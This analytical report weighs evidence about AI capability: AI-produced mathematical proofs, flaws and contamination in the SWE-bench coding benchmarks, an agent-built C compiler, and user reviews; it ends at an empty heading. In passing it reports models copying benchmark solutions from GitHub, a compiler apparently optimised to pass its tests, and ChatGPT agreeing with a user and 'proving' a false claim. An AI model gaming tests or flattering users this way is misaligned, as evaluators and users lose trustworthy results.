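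According to Buckmaster, he and Alpöge had a proof for Euler and an unverified one for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but none for the prize problem, so even a leak would not make OpenAI's proof a copy. In November they went further than OpenAI with a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes can blow up without any outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

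### The enzyme system

A similar dispute arose in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

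Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

If both sides are right, two groups found the same thing independently, which happens often in science. But this case is weaker evidence of what models can do than Navier–Stokes is, because no program can check a biological discovery the way Lean checks a proof, and in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

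### A faster Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform turns n numbers, such as the samples in a sound recording, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each output depends on every input, so the obvious method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, splits the list into two halves, transforms each, and combines the results in about n more steps. If T(n) is the number of steps, then T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n, so T(n) is about n log₂ n. For a million numbers, this reduces the work from a trillion steps to about 20 million.

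In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need slightly fewer than n log n steps, one for the Fourier transform and another for multiplying whole numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new bound for the Fourier transform as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million numbers, that would save less than a thousandth of one step. In November, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform can be done in about n times the square root of log n steps, and that no method can do better in the standard model, where a program may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. This result also has a Lean proof, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026).

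These formulas leave out constant factors, so the November result may not be a big saving in practice, even though the square root of 20 is only about 4.5. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) calls most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are too large for them to be worth using on any practical problem. Aaronson doesn't expect the October algorithm to have any direct use either, but he thinks its ideas could lead to practical advances once people understand them.

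The mathematician David Harvey wrote in an October note on the multiplication algorithm that many experts had believed n log n was the best possible, so a model that only repeated the literature would have reached the wrong conclusion. The algorithm's practical value doesn't matter when judging whether the model copied its answer.

### Copying, luck and reliability

These results refute the claim that the systems that produced them can only copy text verbatim, because there was no finished proof to copy. They also refute the strict claim that models fail whenever a problem is far from their training examples. The weaker claim that models do better close to familiar work fits the First Proof results well. It also fits the Navier–Stokes result, since human mathematicians had already worked out most of the approach, but it is harder to reconcile with the Fourier transform result.

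The results are only indirect evidence against the claim that language models have no internal model of what they write about. It is hard to see how a system could produce a long, correct proof without representing the mathematics in some way, but nobody altered the agents' internal activity to check, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. The results also don't address philosophical objections about meaning.

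None of this shows how reliable a model is on ordinary work. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.001 and N = 10,000, that is over 99.99%, even though a single attempt almost always fails. The formula doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's agents because they shared their work, but many attempts can still produce a success when each one is unlikely to work. When a program can check whether a proof is correct, thousands of failures use up only computing time. Someone who asks a model for a legal summary usually gets one attempt and has to find the mistakes themselves. Mathematics is also about as easy to check as any work, so these successes don't count against the claim that models do well only where answers are easy to check.

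Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes AI capability as a success rate on certain tasks, at some cost and with some amount of human supervision. Announcements of breakthroughs rarely give the success rate. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Of the other problems, the announcement reports a solution only to Euler. Staff had moved agents away from the unsolved problems, so not all of them can fairly be counted as failures, but readers can't calculate a success rate from this information.

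*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, so that failures count as well as successes. TCSExam sets 100 research tasks in theoretical computer science. According to 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026), none of the models it tested could settle an open conjecture alone. That same month, Aaronson wrote about AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the exact exponent for matrix multiplication in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Both reports can be true, because a model working alone on an exam has far less computing power and human direction than a company's campaign to solve a famous problem.

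OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved the agents and passed ideas between them, but the company says those ideas came from the agents. This human direction therefore matters much less for the copying claim than it does for a customer, who may not have a team of mathematicians to decide which partial result is worth pursuing.

### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on the blog of one of the 25 (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but call solving such problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

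Solving a famous problem used to usually require a new method or concept, which others then simplified and taught. A company that aims only for the answer can get it without leaving anything people can learn from. 刘 (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reports the Fields medallists' further complaints that rushed announcements leave too little time to credit earlier work, and that students who can get answers directly may miss the training of finding them. The medallists' objection is about construct validity, because a solved problem used to be good evidence of understanding and may not be when a machine produces the proof.

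Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas about what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already rely on human proofs spread over thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and a community could study AI proofs in the same way.

Making an AI-assisted proof understandable may take a lot of work. A First Proof referee judged a solution by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to be correct and similar in strategy to the human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Buckmaster called the write-up of his AI-assisted Euler proof "AI slop" and apologised for publishing it before he and Alpöge had made it readable.

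## SWE-bench Verified: passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, but ordinary software rarely has such a thorough check. Programmers instead write tests, which run the code on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests can accept bad code or reject good code, and both have happened on SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard measure of how well AI agents program.

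### From bug report to verdict

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, someone who finds a bug in a project can describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer who fixes the bug then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the changes into the official code.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned 2,294 repaired issues from 12 Python projects into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the method. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, then edits the code. The testers then run two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set comes from the human programmer's pull request and fails on the old code. The other passes on the old code and checks that the agent hasn't broken anything. The agent's patch, meaning its set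 of changes, has to pass both.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable before giving it a value. The agent has to find the function and repair it. The hidden test calls kernS on the same input and checks that the result equals 2*x/(x-1). The agent has solved the task if this test passes and the older tests still pass, regardless of how it fixed the bug or how messy its code is.

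Many of the original tasks were less fair. In one, a user asked why the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored an option. To pass, a patch had to display a warning in the exact words the developers later agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of them gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. From those left, OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, taking as many of the longer tasks as possible and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers thought only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour and 196 would take less than 15 minutes, so even a perfect score would mostly reflect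 small repairs.

When SWE-bench Verified launched in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best harness OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record had reached 80.9% by February 2026 but had risen only 6 points in the previous six months. Within about two months of that post, one of SWE-bench's creators, writing on Hacker News as ofirpress, congratulated Anthropic on reaching 93.9% and called the benchmark saturated.

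### Tests that reject correct patches

The slowdown led OpenAI to investigate whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the issue didn't mention.

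An issue about pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a correct patch can fail. A user complained that pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmer fixed this partly by writing a new function called get_annotation. The hidden test file imports that function, but its name appears nowhere in the issue. If the agent fixes the diagrams without creating a function with the same name, the import fails, the tests can't run, and the agent fails the task.

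The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. A model that scored 93.9% must have solved at least about 50 of them. Perhaps some were easier than the engineers thought, or the model guessed the missing details, or the answers were in its training data.

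Later work suggests that overly strict tests are common across the whole set. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two language models whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Both answered yes for 23% of SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that people had already judged, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests. The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

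Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for those tasks and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed, which would raise some entries' scores by as much as 12 points. The looser tests probably also let through some bad patches, which would make these figures too high. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

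### Signs that models had seen the fixes

The projects in SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the issue didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added edit_only around version 4.1.

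OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from one project's original code. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the human fix, including the line numbers. A good programmer could have worked out the fix, a tiny change to two lines, but nobody could deduce the line numbers from an ID. GPT-5 had the answers during these conversations and might have revealed some, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand.

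Remembering the code is particularly useful when the tests are unfair. A model that has seen pylint's code may name its function get_annotation, as the tests require, because it remembers the name, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the code would probably fail.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them. The evidence for exposure is strong, but OpenAI's post doesn't estimate how much it raised scores. As with leaked maths questions, a model that has seen an answer might have solved the problem without it. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of leaks by checking whether the ten best entries did better on older issues, and found no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against leaks, because even the newest issues were public before developers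 trained most of these models.

### Four maintainers review the patches

A project might still reject code that passes the tests. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by asking four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

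The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers said they would merge only 68%, so their decisions were evidently quite noisy or strict. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the noise. The human baseline of 68% is based on 47 patches, so a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

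Maintainers rejected some patches for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't properly fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to get a patch accepted, but far more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was much worse at code quality than the Claude models.

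The comparison with human programmers is unequal because they usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, while the agents had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers only four maintainers and three projects, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

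These results support a moderate form of the claim that models do well only where answers are easy to check. The models were better at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. But the maintainers would have merged many of the patches, so the strict form of the claim is wrong even for these older models.

### How a score can be too low and too high

OpenAI found tests that fail good patches, which makes scores too low, while METR found patches that pass the tests but aren't good enough, which makes scores too high. A single test file can cause both errors. The pylint tests, for example, fail a good patch if it lacks a function called get_annotation, but they would pass a badly written one that has it.

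Suppose a share *a* of an agent's patches are acceptable. The tests wrongly reject a share *r* of the acceptable patches and wrongly pass a share *w* of the others. The agent's score is then

S = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

In a hypothetical example, tests reject 10% of acceptable patches and pass 60% of unacceptable ones. An agent with 50% acceptable patches scores 0.45 + 0.30 = 75%, which is far too high. An agent with 90% acceptable patches scores 0.81 + 0.06 = 87%, which is slightly too low. The agents' scores differ by only 12 points, although the real difference is 40. The example shows why correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate.

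Measurements of the second error depend on the standard used to judge a patch. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write extra tests for individual patches, based on each task's requirements, and kept only tests that the human solution passed. Across five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, 34.4% of the successful runs failed at least one of these tests. That is lower than the maintainers' rejection rate, but the two studies used different sets of models and tasks. Yao and colleagues also counted only violations of the task's requirements, while a maintainer can reject code for being hard to read.

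METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 issues, and found just one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would accept. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but METR didn't choose the patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The two studies also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers examined the hardest tasks and asked whether the tests could reject a working fix, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge.

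### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects. The tasks cover several programming languages, and each includes a problem description and a written list of requirements. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. One test wrongly rejected "true" as the answer to whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

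By July, OpenAI agreed that the problem was serious. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and retracts the company's recommendation. AI agents working with a human researcher had identified 200 faulty tasks, and a separate team of engineers had identified 249. In one, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models were copying the solution from the project's recorded history.

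In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but didn't list the tasks it considered faulty. Without that list, other people can't check OpenAI's judgements or recalculate scores on the sound tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version that Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October 2026. They removed 89 tasks and repaired another 391, leaving 642. The removed and repaired tasks make up about 66% of the original set, much more than OpenAI's 30%, partly because more than half of the repairs only changed the grading files. When engineers rewrote instructions to resolve a confirmed fault, another engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

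The new version also blocks internet access while the agent works. In an earlier check, a model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it still passed only 237 of them once the testers blocked the site. Blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from remembering solutions it saw in training, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on these fixes.

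Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks, their scores were 98.0%, 90.2% and 52.9%. The repairs clearly made a difference. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. Its instructions had led agents to answer "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No system had solved the task in the team's earlier runs, but once the instructions included the missing detail, all five systems that tried it succeeded.

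Such additions make the grading fairer but the tasks less like ordinary work, where a user who reports a bug seldom specifies the exact output. A score of 99.4% shows that an agent can carry out a precise specification in a large codebase, but maintainers might not merge the result, because the tests still don't measure readability.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tries to include the maintainer's standard in the grading. Practising engineers wrote 100 new tasks, each with a grader that gives partial credit but also lists faults that would make a maintainer reject the patch. The typical request is 148 words long, while the typical solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable with SWE-bench Pro scores, because Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult.

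### The same model in different harnesses

Liu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Verified leaderboard with nine different harnesses, with scores from 33.6% to 63.4%. Across models that appeared with more than one harness, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. The harness may not account for all of this gap, because different teams submitted the entries at different times. Even repeat entries with the same model and harness differed by a median of 5.4 points.

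*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published results for newer models, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give figures for SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues ran three downloadable models in three harnesses each. These are the lowest and highest percentages for some of the models:

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest | Highest |
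|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 33.6 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 52.8 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Pro | 45.9 | 55.4 |
| Inkling | Pro V2 | 84.1 | 91.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Pro V2 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Pro V2 | 95.6 | 96.6 |

The gaps look smaller for stronger models, which may need less help from the software around them. But a model that solves 96% of the tasks in its worst harness has little room to improve, so the pattern may only reflect easy tasks. On *SWE-Serve* (2026), a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in a minimal harness and 69.8% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly worse in OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark has only 53 tasks, so chance could explain the differences, but there is no sign that the companies' own harnesses helped their models.

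Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. They say an experiment that varied both could prove them wrong. The test of three models in three harnesses was a small experiment of this kind, and its result was evidence against their claim. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. However, most of these runs succeeded, and on ARC-AGI-3 the harness made a big difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. How much the harness matters probably depends on whether the task fits in the model's working memory without much help.

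Small differences between companies' announced scores therefore mean little, especially when each company uses its own harness. Even with identical tasks and grading, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two neighbouring entries in the top 30 on the Verified leaderboard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

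A model can get similar scores in two harnesses but use many more tokens in one of them. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the minimal harness and half as many in another, called Pi, where its score was only 1.5 points lower.

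## A C compiler built by agents, and users' reviews of new models

Most SWE-bench tasks are small repairs to existing programs. People who use agents for their own purposes also try much bigger jobs, and they notice things a benchmark score doesn't measure, such as how closely they have to watch the agent. Some document a whole project that anyone can inspect, and others write a paragraph on a forum.

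### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes how agents at Anthropic wrote one for C, the main language of the Linux operating system. Carlini ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, each in a loop that restarted it whenever it finished. An agent claimed a task by writing a short text file naming it, and later merged its changes into the shared code. No agent was in charge, and none had internet access.

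Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. They generated 140 million tokens, about 1,400 for every line of the finished program, so most of what they wrote did not end up in it.

According to Carlini, the compiler can build the database Postgres, the game Doom, and a version of Linux that boots on three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also produced a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

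Carlini lists several limits. The compiler's code for the first stage of starting Linux on an x86 processor takes up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so GCC, the standard free compiler, compiles that stage instead. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix some of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked.

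Nobody supervised the agents step by step, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the harness. He collected test suites, wrote build scripts for real programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. He kept the tests' output short so that it wouldn't fill the model's working memory, and added a quick option that ran only a sample of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had miscompiled something in its share, and repeating this with smaller shares narrowed down the fault. The agents could then work on different bugs.

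In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers, gives a calculation that helps explain why the tests mattered so much. The compiler has 351 files. If a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9^351, or about 1 in 10 quadrillion. But if a test reliably caught each faulty file, the agents would only have to redo those files and would need about 351/0.9 = 390 attempts in total, though real tests don't isolate faults this neatly.

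### How the compiler did in other people's tests

Because Anthropic published the code, outsiders could check Carlini's account. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that the compiler compiled all 2,844 C files in a standard Linux configuration without an error, but linking then failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain the difference.

The same tester compiled SQLite, a widely used database program, with both compilers. The two versions gave the same answers to every query, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC took 2 hours and 6 minutes with the new compiler. A single query accounted for about 98% of that time, and the rest of the benchmark was roughly ten times slower than with GCC. The tester blames slow individual steps, repeated a billion times. Repetition can't explain why that query took 158,000 times as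 long as with GCC, because repeating a step doesn't change how many times slower it is. The copy of SQLite built with the new compiler was probably using a much worse method for that query, perhaps because of a compiler bug that didn't change the answer.

The most popular complaint was that the compiler failed on "Hello world", the traditional first program and the example in its own instructions. It failed because, on some systems, it looked for two standard files in the wrong place. This is an installation fault, so it is weak evidence of how well the compiler translates C.

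Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, judged from the code that the agents had optimised for passing tests. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) predicted that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite. Evidence on this prediction comes from two tools, made by John Regehr's research group, that test compilers on random programs. Someone found that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr (2026) then had OpenAI's Codex fix the bugs as he found them. After 11 fixes, neither tool found another mistranslation in about 200,000 programs.

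So Lattner was right that the compiler failed on unfamiliar programs, but the failures came from a small number of repairable mistakes. Regehr points out that the design could instead have been so specialised for its original tests that nobody could extend it. However, his tools generate programs that use only part of the C language, and he still wouldn't call the compiler even a useful prototype by professional standards.

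Jones found that the compiler also accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that declare two variables with the same name in the same scope. He attributes this to training data that consist mostly of working code. The project's goals could also explain it, because compiling Linux or SQLite never requires rejecting a faulty program.

### Whether the agents copied an existing compiler

C compilers are among the most thoroughly documented programs, and several have public source code. Lattner says GCC and LLVM were clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He sees "nothing novel" in the new compiler, which uses LLVM's names for some of its internal operations. The agents could also compare their compiler against GCC.

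Lattner doesn't dismiss the project for this, since he learned from GCC when he built a C compiler. Comparing their compiler with GCC let the agents see which files it had compiled incorrectly, but they still had to find and fix the causes. Regehr's group also tests compilers by comparing them with each other. But a team writing a new kind of program has no finished version to compare with, so the project is better evidence about rebuilding known software than about inventing new software.

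Jones first suspected that the agents had pieced together existing compilers, because the code was so well organised, but he searched for some of its comments and found no matches. Waldek Hebisch replied on a compiler newsgroup, in *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler* (2026), that renaming variables and rearranging code are mechanical changes that would hide the origin. A text search could therefore prove copying if it found long matching passages, but finding none doesn't rule out a reworked copy.

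Shared oddities are better evidence, because programmers working independently seldom make the same obscure mistakes. Commenters online reported about 30 unusual cases in which the compiler behaved just like chibicc, a small open-source compiler. They also said that the agents had chibicc's source code available as test material. If so, the agents' logs would show whether they opened it, which can't be determined by comparing the finished programs.

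Larger comparisons exist for other software. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, had agents rebuild 186 public programs from written specifications, without internet access. They cut the agents' code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated what share of these runs also occurred in the original program. These are the results for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Programs that passed every test | Highest overlap | Programs with over 50% overlap |
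|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 |

Some Claude models evidently reproduced large parts of a few programs from memory. But GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as the best of them, although its code overlapped little with the originals, so a model can succeed without reproducing them. Reproducing the original didn't guarantee success either. Opus 5 passed only 9.6 percentage points more often on the programs with high overlap than on the others, and Fable 5 did no better on them. Ding and colleagues don't report how much two independently written versions of the same program would overlap, so the lower overlap figures may reflect only standard phrases.

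Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler, never exceeded a third. This makes it less likely that the model recited a whole compiler from memory, but doesn't rule it out, because GCC and LLVM are far better known than most of these programs.

Another check is to forbid the original's programming language, which makes recalled code harder to use. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applied this restriction, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower, while three GPT models scored higher. The Claude models may have relied on recalled code, or they may write worse code in the other languages.

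*ProgramBench* also shows that a demonstration can be far from typical performance. Its agents had to reproduce 200 programs, each from a working copy and its instructions, and Opus 4.6 didn't fully succeed on any of them. But it spent only about $11 on each program, compared with $20,000 on the compiler, and it had no test suite prepared by a person. The scoring was also much stricter, since failing one test out of hundreds counted as failure, so even a compiler that passes 99% of its tests would have failed.

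The compiler therefore weakens the claim that models can only copy text verbatim. It barely affects the claim that their ability fades as tasks get further from the training data, because few programs are closer to that data than a C compiler. Work without a published answer, such as the recent mathematical proofs, is much better evidence on that second claim. The compiler is stronger evidence that models are useful, at least for software with very thorough tests.

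### What users notice

AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (Interconnects, 2026) compares two coding models released on the same day in February. Lambert used both for several days and "barely looked at the evaluation scores", because he no longer expected them to show which model was better.

Lambert found that he had to "babysit" GPT-5.3-Codex with detailed instructions for routine jobs, such as tidying up and submitting a set of changes. Without them, it sometimes skipped files or put things in odd places. He could usually trust Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what he wanted. Both models sometimes ignored an instruction when he gave them several at once. SWE-bench doesn't test for this, because each task gives the agent a single issue.

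Lambert also thought that Codex was slightly better at the actual programming, but he based much of this on other people's opinions. Such opinions can change quickly. He recalls that many people put Google back in the lead when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, but that within a few months it had almost no influence on coding agents.

The business professor Ethan Mollick, who had access to Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, tried a wider range of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys and a knob into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model studied the keyboard's two control apps, found a way to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

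Mollick also asked the model for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before launch because he worried the business would take customers' money without giving them anything worthwhile. The trial therefore shows that the model can write a plausible business plan, but not that it can run a business.

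Mollick's third project was a website based on a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and some other AI models checked the site and found no major errors, but he called the first version "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The second contained a childish game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. This kind of failure is much easier to find through use, because an answer key can't easily test whether a website is dull.

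Programmers on a Python forum were more sceptical. In the thread *Claude Code – how much hype, how much true wizardry?*, a reviewer of open-source contributions writes that these tools work only for people who can check the results. The reviewer says programmers often end up throwing away the model's changes and typing the code themselves, because that is faster than checking. In terms of the earlier formula, instructing and checking then take more time than the model saves. The reviewer also finds that most AI-assisted contributions are bad, and that experienced programmers make mistakes with AI that they would never have made without it.

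Other participants in the Python thread ran small trials. One asked a chatbot about a conjecture on sorting text, and its supposed counterexample depended on "b" coming before "a" in the alphabet. Another told ChatGPT that a true mathematical statement was wrong. ChatGPT agreed and "proved" the false version, citing real references but reversing what they said. It rejected the same person's claim that 1 = 0.

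A third participant asked Gemini why Python is slow to search for the pattern "T+S", meaning one or more Ts followed by an S. In a text of n Ts and no S, the program reads all n, fails, starts again at the second T, reads n − 1, and so on, so the work grows with the square of n. The solution is to forbid a match from starting right after a T. Gemini produced this solution even with web search switched off. But it also recommended a feature that stops the program from backtracking within one attempt, which doesn't help because the program still starts again at every T. Its answer also wrongly described this feature as missing from Python, which had added it in 2022.

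### Chosen tasks, skilled users and early access

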